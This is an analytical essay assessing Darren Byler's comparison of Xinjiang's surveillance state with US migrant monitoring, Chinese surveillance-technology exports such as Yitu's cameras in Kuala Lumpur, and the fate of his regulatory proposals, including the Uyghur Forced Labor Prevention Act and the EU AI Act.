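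A Guatemalan asylum seeker told Boe she was afraid that her location monitor, or *grillete* (shackle), would let agents see where she met other people and learn "where undocumented migrants congregate". Three weeks later, in August 2019, ICE arrested 680 workers in Mississippi's poultry industry in one of the largest immigration raids in a decade. Some of their children came home from school to empty houses. According to Byler, an affidavit shows that agents relied on location data from monitors worn by Latin American women who had found work in the industry.

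This is good evidence of a specific similarity. ICE put the monitors on particular women, then used the data against everyone who worked beside them, much as police in Xinjiang used one person's phone to find the next suspect. But agents normally write a sworn affidavit because they have to justify themselves to a judge. Byler could describe how ICE used the monitors because a legal document recorded it, while for Xinjiang he has had to depend on leaks and on people who got out.

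The labour comparison is less convincing. Byler places undocumented workers in America and assigned workers in Xinjiang on "the same continuum of unfreedom" because fear of the authorities keeps both groups in badly paid jobs. But the Chinese state sent workers to factories and held them there, while American authorities in Mississippi took 680 workers away from their employers. Byler partly acknowledges this difference when he calls the Chinese state's role in assigning jobs unparalleled.

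He also thinks the two systems have different aims. American monitoring pushes migrants to the margins of cities, "out of sight", but generally leaves their religion and social institutions alone. Xinjiang's system keeps Muslims within view so that officials can change them. This seems the most important difference in his comparison, because keeping quiet is sometimes enough to be left alone under American monitoring, while people in Xinjiang had to attend flag-raisings, sing and post support for government policy on WeChat.

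Byler cites Sarah Brayne, who studied policing in Los Angeles and found what she calls "system avoidance", in which people stay away from hospitals, schools, banks and other institutions that keep records. Uyghurs tried something similar by going back to older phones, but much of the system in Xinjiang was compulsory. The Intercept found that people who failed to submit biometric data faced fines and that officials reported them to police. Missing a flag-raising was also on the list of signs of extremism.

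American surveillance has continued to develop since Byler and Boe worked together. Kang reported in September 2025 that AI systems were helping to track and detain migrants in the United States, and that President Trump had rolled back an order by his predecessor meant to protect civil rights from new surveillance technology. Palantir's role in ordinary policing now includes forecasting. In *Fighting Pre-Crime*, Spitler (2026) writes that police have been buying the latest version of Gotham, Palantir's data platform, on assurances that it can pinpoint where crimes may happen. These assurances are sales claims, similar to those Landasoft made.

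### Authoritarian lock-in

Byler makes a more general argument in his handout and slides for the New Mexico legislators. Predictive policing, he says, uses AI to forecast crimes or to indicate which people and groups are likely to commit them. The most common objection is that it disguises racial profiling as technology, and he calls Xinjiang the "limit case" of this. He also warns of "authoritarian lock-in", in which authoritarian governments use predictive tools to eliminate morally legitimate activities that threaten their power. To do this, he says, they need antidemocratic laws as well as the tools. Yet he says that deliberate, malicious use of surveillance technology is "not significantly different" from its misuse by democratic governments, and cites studies, including Brayne's, of the burdens it places on minorities.

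The Yang family, farmers in the eastern province of Jiangsu, are an example of lock-in. Local officials wanted their acre and a half of land, and the Yangs have tried to take their complaint to Beijing about 20 times in recent years. Police receive their train tickets, hotel bookings and messages, and Kang reports that masked men often seize them before they leave. In June 2015 a judge ruled that officials had taken the land illegally. Within weeks, police across China had detained hundreds of people in a crackdown on human rights lawyers, and officials told the Yangs that the ruling was being overturned.

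Police used software to learn where the Yangs were going, but the Yangs lost their case because the court could not protect its own ruling. Nobody had to call them terrorists, which suggests that the terrorist label explains who suffers most in Xinjiang better than it explains why the Chinese state builds such systems.

The Yangs' case also makes it hard to accept Byler's last two steps together. If lock-in requires antidemocratic laws, then a country without them differs significantly from one that has them. He may mean only that the harm to an individual is the same. That is often true, since someone whom police wrongly detain because of a computer's output loses the same weeks whether or not anyone intended it. But "lock-in" is about whether people can get rid of the system afterwards, and that depends heavily on the laws.

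### Courts, the press and false equivalence

Some American cities have got rid of such systems, but Uyghur neighbourhoods could not have voted out the IJOP. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that forecast where property crimes would happen, in the spring of 2020 after years of local resistance. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June and Oakland followed in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

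Human Rights Watch likewise argues that China and the United States differ less in how they use and misuse particular technologies than in the "radically different legal and political contexts" around them. American agencies answer, at least in principle, to courts, elected representatives, a free press and an active civil society, while in China the Party controls the courts, the police and the media. The group does not think these checks are secure or quick. The core American powers to collect data in bulk expired seven years after Edward Snowden revealed the country's mass surveillance in 2013, and Los Angeles used PredPol for about a decade.

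Byler grants much of this, and his handout warns that AI is developing faster than legal safeguards. His better reply is that these safeguards protect some people much more than others. A citizen of Los Angeles can campaign against PredPol, but an asylum seeker wearing an ankle monitor cannot vote and may be afraid to complain. The comparison with Xinjiang is strongest for people like her, and extending it to Americans in general creates a false equivalence.

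Franceschini raised a related objection with Byler, that writing about global capitalism might play down the responsibility of the Chinese authorities. Byler answered that the camps would probably not have been possible without Xi Jinping, Chen Quanguo and the Party-state. But he said that blaming only leaders hides the economic conditions behind the conflict and encourages a Cold War story in which surveillance is a Chinese problem. This is a fair answer about causes, but it leaves open how alike the two countries are. Chinese officials also make the comparison for their own purposes. When Kang asked the Xinjiang government about its surveillance, it replied that Western countries use such technology too and called the United States "a true surveillance state".

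### Whether errors weaken the system

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) questions whether prediction helps autocrats as much as Byler's lock-in premise assumes. It starts from the fact that any predictive system needs a threshold above which it labels a person risky. If the threshold is low, police sweep up innocent people and cause resentment, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Better software cannot remove this choice, because real threats are so rare. Suppose a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It will flag about ten threats and roughly 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

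Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and that local officials distort the data to please their superiors. Governments therefore swing between tightening and loosening, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's pandemic health codes, which gave each person a colour that decided where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anger at such controls grew until protests broke out across the country that November, and in December the government abruptly lifted most of the controls.

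A good deal of evidence from Xinjiang supports the technical half of this argument. The Intercept found authorities trying to weed out "filler" tips that police and residents had submitted to raise their numbers. It also found police reports of complaints from people whose phones had been checked three times in a night. Kang describes Landasoft engineers rushing to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people whom the software had wrongly rated high-risk.

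The political half fits Xinjiang much less well, because it depends on false alarms harming the government, and there they seem to have done it very little harm. Nureli Abliz, one of the regional government's former engineers, told Kang that officials thought it better to seize thousands of innocent people than to miss one criminal. In one week of 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them. The health codes angered people all over China, including the Han majority, whereas the detentions fell mainly on minorities who could not safely protest.

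The arithmetic also depends on what counts as an error. Terrorists are rare, but many people pray or have relatives abroad. If the aim is to change how Muslims live, software that finds a Quran reading on a phone has worked as intended. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for identifying known people and for filtering content with predictable cues, and Xinjiang's checkpoints and phone searches needed little more than that. Their argument does weaken the idea that such a government depends on prediction to stay in power. They note that cameras failed to stop mass protests in Iran in January 2026, and that the regime survived by shooting people.

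Accuracy mattered little in the case of Parida Qabylqai, a Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital in Xinjiang. In February 2018, she learned that the IJOP had flagged her for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought it was a mistake, but after looking her up and seeing her name, told her she would end up in the camps. An officer gave her a confession to sign and would not say what she had done. She told Kang that because her name was on the list, "they didn't need to explain anything".

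## Chinese surveillance exports and the rules Byler proposes

According to Byler, Chinese firms built Xinjiang's surveillance tools partly from American and Israeli ones. He argues that this work then gave the firms money and data to develop products for sale elsewhere.

### What the firms gained in Xinjiang

Much of the money came through contracts for "safe city" systems, which police use to monitor a whole city with networked cameras and a platform for analysing the footage. Byler writes in his paper for the New Lines Institute that Xinjiang led the country in giving such work to private technology firms. Dahua, a camera maker, received more than $900 million in 2017 for surveillance systems there, and its rival Hikvision received nearly $300 million. The state froze some of this funding late in 2017, but by 2018 the region's market for security and information technology had still grown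 to an estimated $8 billion, with close to 1,400 firms competing for contracts.

The firms could also test products on people who could not refuse. Byler thinks this gave them an advantage over Western competitors, who had to worry about lawsuits, protests and shareholders. In Shannon Tiezzi's interview with him, *Darren Byler on Life in Xinjiang, ‘China’s High-Tech Penal Colony’* (2021), he said that companies working with state security get state capital and enormous datasets for refining their algorithms.

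Three economists whom Byler cites in his New Mexico handout provide good evidence that police data helps firms build other products. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman identified 7,837 Chinese firms that made face-recognition AI and found 28,023 government contracts involving at least one of them. They counted the software each firm had registered with a ministry and used a machine-learning model to sort it into government and commercial products.

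The economists compared two groups of firms that had won a first contract with a public security agency. In one group, 387 firms got that contract from a prefecture with many surveillance cameras per person; in the other, 532 firms got it from a prefecture with few. They did not compare contract winners with other firms because the winners may simply be better firms. Both groups gained a police customer, but the first probably gained much more footage. Over the next three years, the first group released about 1.9 more commercial products than the second, a rise of 20.2 per cent on the level before the contract, and 2.9 more government products, a rise of 51.9 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference.

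Byler summarises this as showing that firms "build commercial applications" within two years of a state security contract. That is slightly inaccurate, because the firms had on average registered about nine commercial products before their first police contract. The study found that more data led to more products. The economists inferred each firm's access to data from the number of local cameras, and their model identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 per cent of the time. A bigger problem for Byler's purposes is that the study covers all of China and does not count exports, so it cannot show that any product sold abroad came from Xinjiang.

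Byler infers the link between a company's security products and its other products from what it made alongside the security products and afterwards. He does not claim to have traced a link directly. In *Zero Blind Spots*, his interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gives the example of Dahua, which used algorithms from the Chinese face-recognition firm Yitu in "smart camp" systems in Xinjiang. Dahua also developed "smart campus" systems that track pupils in eastern China. Both systems follow known people around a closed site, so the inference is reasonable, but Dahua could have developed the two side by side or learned from the schools first.

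His other Dahua example is Amazon, which in April 2020 received 1,500 of the company's heat-sensing camera systems, worth about $10 million, to check warehouse workers for signs of COVID-19. This is weak evidence that data from Xinjiang was used elsewhere, since measuring temperature does not require data on Uyghur faces. It is better evidence that Dahua kept important customers despite its work in Xinjiang. The US Commerce Department had put the company on its Entity List six months earlier. The list restricts exports to a firm but does not stop Americans from buying from it. Byler wrongly writes that listed firms may not buy or sell in the United States, which would have made Amazon's purchase illegal. His 2023 handout correctly says that the list restricts exports to these firms, but wrongly attributes it to the Treasury.

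### Yitu's cameras in Kuala Lumpur

Byler's most detailed foreign case is Kuala Lumpur. He describes it in an essay for *2020–21 Wilson China Fellowship*, edited by Denmark and Myers (2021), and calls his research there preliminary. An auxiliary police force gave its officers body cameras with Yitu's face-recognition software, and Byler says they used them to monitor mosques and other busy places. The city had more than 150,000 refugees. Most were Rohingya, a Muslim people from Myanmar, but a few were Uyghurs who had fled China and travelled along the Rohingya's routes. Malaysian law does not recognise refugee status, so many of the refugees lived as undocumented immigrants. A Uyghur who had escaped Xinjiang could therefore be scanned by software from a company that, according to Byler, had worked on detecting Uyghur faces automatically.

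Byler writes that the cameras compared faces with a database of more than a billion images hosted by Yitu. Reports from the time describe a much smaller system. Azmi (2018), in *Face forward*, counted 67 cameras, all offline, whose footage officers had to download at the station. The force said it would match faces only against data from the Royal Malaysia Police. A Yitu manager boasted that the software could search 1.8 billion faces in under three seconds, and Byler may have mistaken this claim about speed for a description of the Malaysian database. Li, in *Malaysian police wear Chinese start-up’s AI camera to identify suspected criminals*, also reported that officers could only review footage after the event. The system remained linked to China through its algorithm, which Yitu planned to keep training there and updating.

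Byler's main conclusion still holds after this correction, because it concerns what police did with the cameras. Drawing on research by Shae Frydenlund, he says police use of the cameras mostly made parts of Kuala Lumpur off limits to undocumented refugees and pushed them towards the margins and low-paid work. The authorities wanted to stop certain people and ideas from circulating, but did not try to remake the refugees' beliefs or take over their institutions. Byler compares this to surveillance of migrants in the United States and Europe, and to policing in Xinjiang before 2014.

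The Malaysian force considered putting cameras in several mosques in Shah Alam, near the capital, to find people on a police list, whereas in Ürümchi going to the mosque was itself the offence. One Ürümchi police station reported that attendance at its local mosque had fallen by 96.52 per cent in early 2018. The station said people were afraid to pray because they had heard that more than 200 visits would mean "education", the usual euphemism for the camps.

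Results like that took a lot of labour. In one week of April 2018, 40 officers in Qidaowan, an Ürümchi precinct of about 36,000 people, searched 2,057 phones and scanned 935 faces by hand. Byler argues that a safe city elsewhere will not have the same effects without this kind of ideologically committed workforce and the power to detain people outside the law. He told Tiezzi that he did not expect "new Xinjiangs" on China's other frontiers, though he thought the experience in Xinjiang would influence how China used technology in future.

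Kuala Lumpur now has 10,000 cameras with face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Malaysia rolls out 10,000 smart CCTVs with FRT across Kuala Lumpur* (2026). They feed a platform that issues alerts automatically. Whoever supplied them, undocumented people will find them harder to avoid than 67 offline body cameras. But these people were already in legal danger, since officers can detain them without face recognition. Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia New Refugee Registration System Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that over 210,000 refugees and asylum seekers are registered with the United Nations, including 125,000 Rohingya. Their UN cards confer no legal status, and a Myanmar activist told Human Rights Watch that officers detain people who carry them.

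### How far the exports have spread

Byler's 2023 slides cite a report on Dahua and Hikvision systems in border cities in the Mexican states of Chihuahua, Coahuila, Baja California and Nuevo León. He uses it to illustrate the firms' "unlimited market potential" in competition with American and Israeli companies. The slide refers to the "purchase and/or use" of the systems but does not describe what Mexican police did with them, so the case is evidence of a market but not yet of harm.

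Byler writes that as many as 100 countries have bought safe city systems from Chinese firms, citing the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, but this figure is probably too high. Greitens's *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) found at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese police surveillance platforms between 2008 and 2019. The figure of more than 100 came from Huawei, the largest supplier, and she warns that such companies have reasons to exaggerate. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, identifies only 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries.

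Biometric Update's *How China outsells everyone on facial recognition surveillance* (2023) reports that China had 83 trading partners for face recognition technology between 2008 and 2021, while the United States had 48. The gap is much smaller for AI exports in general, where *China Is the World's Biggest Face Recognition Dealer* attributes 250 of 1,636 deals to China and 215 to the United States. Both countries are large sellers, which supports Byler's view that the trade is not uniquely Chinese.

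Evidence since then is mostly about individual buyers. Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* (2024) describes a face-recognition system that the São Paulo military police had recently deployed. Its cameras come from Dahua and its recognition technology from Corsight, an Israeli company, so a ban on Chinese or Israeli products alone would have removed only half the system. A more alarming but much less certain example comes from Fair Observer's opinion article *Beijing’s Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan* (2026), which says that Huawei and the Taliban have "allegedly" discussed a surveillance network that some fear China could use to track Uyghurs in Afghanistan.

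### Why governments buy

Greitens thinks that critics in Washington neglect the buyers when they describe these sales as China exporting authoritarianism, as they often do. She found that countries with high crime rates are more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, as are countries that matter strategically to China. A country's level of democracy made little difference. The people who choose a system are often mayors or governors who want less crime and more investment before the next election, and China's ready-made systems are quick to install.

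Local politics can also change the terms of surveillance deals. In 2018 the Philippines agreed to a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and another Chinese company, with a Chinese state bank lending about 94 per cent of the cost. After legislators raised privacy concerns, the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would handle all the data. In Malta, after citizens objected to face recognition in a Huawei project, the project's director said that Huawei would not operate the equipment or have direct access to it. These were promises, and Greitens had no systematic information on how many contracts contained such protections.

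CSIS is more worried about who buys the technology. It found that 71 per cent of Huawei's agreements were in countries that Freedom House, an American group that scores political rights, rated "partly free" or "not free". But a country's income predicted purchases about as well as its level of freedom did, and CSIS also concluded that local laws and institutions shape how police use the technology. It is also unclear whether the systems reduce crime. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 per cent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its systems covered, but Kenya's police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.

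Much of this matches Byler's view. In his Kuala Lumpur essay, he also says that a system's effects depend on the institutions around it, and if democracies and autocracies both want these products, surveillance is not a uniquely Chinese problem. He cites Ecuador, Uganda and Zambia, where governments used Huawei systems against political opponents. Greitens mentions the same countries, but adds that a system can reduce crime and help a government repress people at the same time. She considered the evidence on either effect outside China "thin to nonexistent".

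They differ on whom local law protects. Maltese citizens could complain about a camera project, but local law gives a Rohingya refugee in Kuala Lumpur as little protection as American law gives the asylum seekers Byler discusses. Greitens's findings also pose a problem for Byler, because a mayor who believes that cameras prevent murders will not easily accept a ban, and Byler says little about what that mayor should do instead. In his 2021 essay, he proposes community-led policing and "democratically-driven" alternatives to surveillance technology, without describing how they would work.

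### From sanctions to a universal ban

Most of what Byler recommended in 2020 was aimed at China. He wanted the United States to stop sales of consumer products from companies on the Entity List and to prosecute violations. Only 17 Xinjiang-related companies were on the list at the time, and he wanted sanctions on many more of the 1,400 or so technology firms involved and on hundreds of manufacturers. He called for detailed reports on the camps and a law against importing the products of Uyghur forced labour. He also wanted the government to use its funding to make universities, publishers and research institutes stop collaborating with listed firms.

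Byler's last proposal, which he thought perhaps the most important, was a worldwide ban on "passive" or involuntary biometric and data surveillance. The United States would pass a law and then work with allies on a new legal instrument, so that American and Chinese companies would have to meet the same standard.

Byler told Tiezzi that the surveillance technologies in Xinjiang are largely the same as those at North American borders, where officers may scan a traveller's face and search their phone. But police in Xinjiang use them everywhere, as though Uyghurs were crossing half a dozen borders a day. If the tools are largely the same, punishing Chinese firms leaves them available for use on other people with few rights. Byler's American examples include Microsoft, which funded a company that tracked Palestinians, and Google, which supplied maps to the company that tracks asylum seekers for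 US immigration authorities. He also says that some engineers left Adobe for Chinese surveillance firms and returned after the United States put those firms on its trade lists.

Taken literally, though, the ban would cover much ordinary police work, including looking for a murder suspect on a station's cameras. Byler is more cautious in his 2021 essay, where he calls for a global body to regulate harmful surveillance "on a company and country neutral basis" and for laws that limit biometric surveillance to specific purposes. This is more workable, but somebody has to choose the purposes. Greitens notes that from 2016 to late 2019 only Chinese companies submitted proposals on surveillance standards to the UN's telecommunications agency, which had approved half of them. A global body could therefore end up writing rules that favor the companies selling the technology.

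By July 2023 Byler was more worried about the pace of change. Byler's New Mexico handout warns that AI is outpacing the legal safeguards that set other countries apart from China. If so, a democracy could drift towards China's practices without anyone voting for them. In Kuala Lumpur, police went from a small trial to a city-wide network in eight years, while refugees still had no legal status. The city is a good example of the pace, though not of a democracy losing protections it once had.

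That handout appears to be Byler's latest detailed statement on regulation. A March 2024 article by Byler, listed on ChinaFile, is about Xinjiang's authorities applying laws retroactively to prosecute religious leaders.

### What became of the proposals

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in December 2021, has come closest to what Byler wanted. Since June 2022, American customs officers have presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer can prove otherwise. Fair Observer describes the result as "an almost total block" on the region's goods. The European Union adopted a ban in 2024 that applies to forced labour in any country but requires the authorities to prove that forced labour was used. Both laws deal with the labour side of what Byler calls terror capitalism, but neither stops a company from using data it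 collected in Xinjiang to improve its cameras.

The investigation Byler asked for has only partly succeeded. In June 2020 the United States enacted the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act, which required government reports on the abuses. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity.

Sanctions have had mixed results. Millward and Peterson wrote in September 2020 that the Entity List had not significantly slowed the listed companies, and that sanctioning every firm involved in Xinjiang, which is close to what Byler had proposed, was infeasible. There were more signs of pressure by the end of 2024. Hikvision and Dahua each cancelled five contracts in Xinjiang, and Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DoD’s list* (2025) says that sanctions had reportedly forced Hikvision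 to lay off about a thousand workers. Dahua gave no reason for its cancellations. Falling demand may have contributed, since Byler had said in 2021 that some checkpoints in northern Xinjiang were out of use because of broken equipment and a lack of money and urgency.

American components still reach the region. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) found that the vocational school's student-tracking system relied on American processors, graphics cards and face-recognition hardware. The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under sanctions. Kondi concludes that the procurement networks behind such projects are designed to stay ahead of export controls. Technology companies have added to the problem by lobbying against tighter controls in Washington, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China’s growing surveillance network,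 report shows* (2025).

Research collaboration has also continued. The Hoover Institution's *Eyes Wide Open* examines CASIA, a Chinese research institute that does medical work and also helps police with mass surveillance, particularly in Xinjiang. The report finds that American universities and companies collaborate extensively with CASIA and scrutinize the risks too little. Byler's proposal would not necessarily have covered these collaborations, because he wanted to cut off collaboration with listed companies, and much of the relevant research happens in institutes with many other purposes.

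No worldwide ban on involuntary surveillance exists. The closest law is the European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Except in some police work, it bans using biometric data to infer someone's race or religion. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes.

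These rules bind any firm that sells such a system in the European Union, whatever its home country, as Byler wanted. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and it does not stop European firms from exporting systems they may not sell there. Its limits on live face recognition would not have covered Kuala Lumpur's original body cameras, because officers searched the footage after recording it.

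The exception for terrorism bears most directly on Byler's argument. It lets police use live face recognition to prevent a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and his account of Xinjiang is largely about how much a government can justify by calling people terrorists. But the Act requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use, normally in advance, and Xinjiang's police faced no comparable check.
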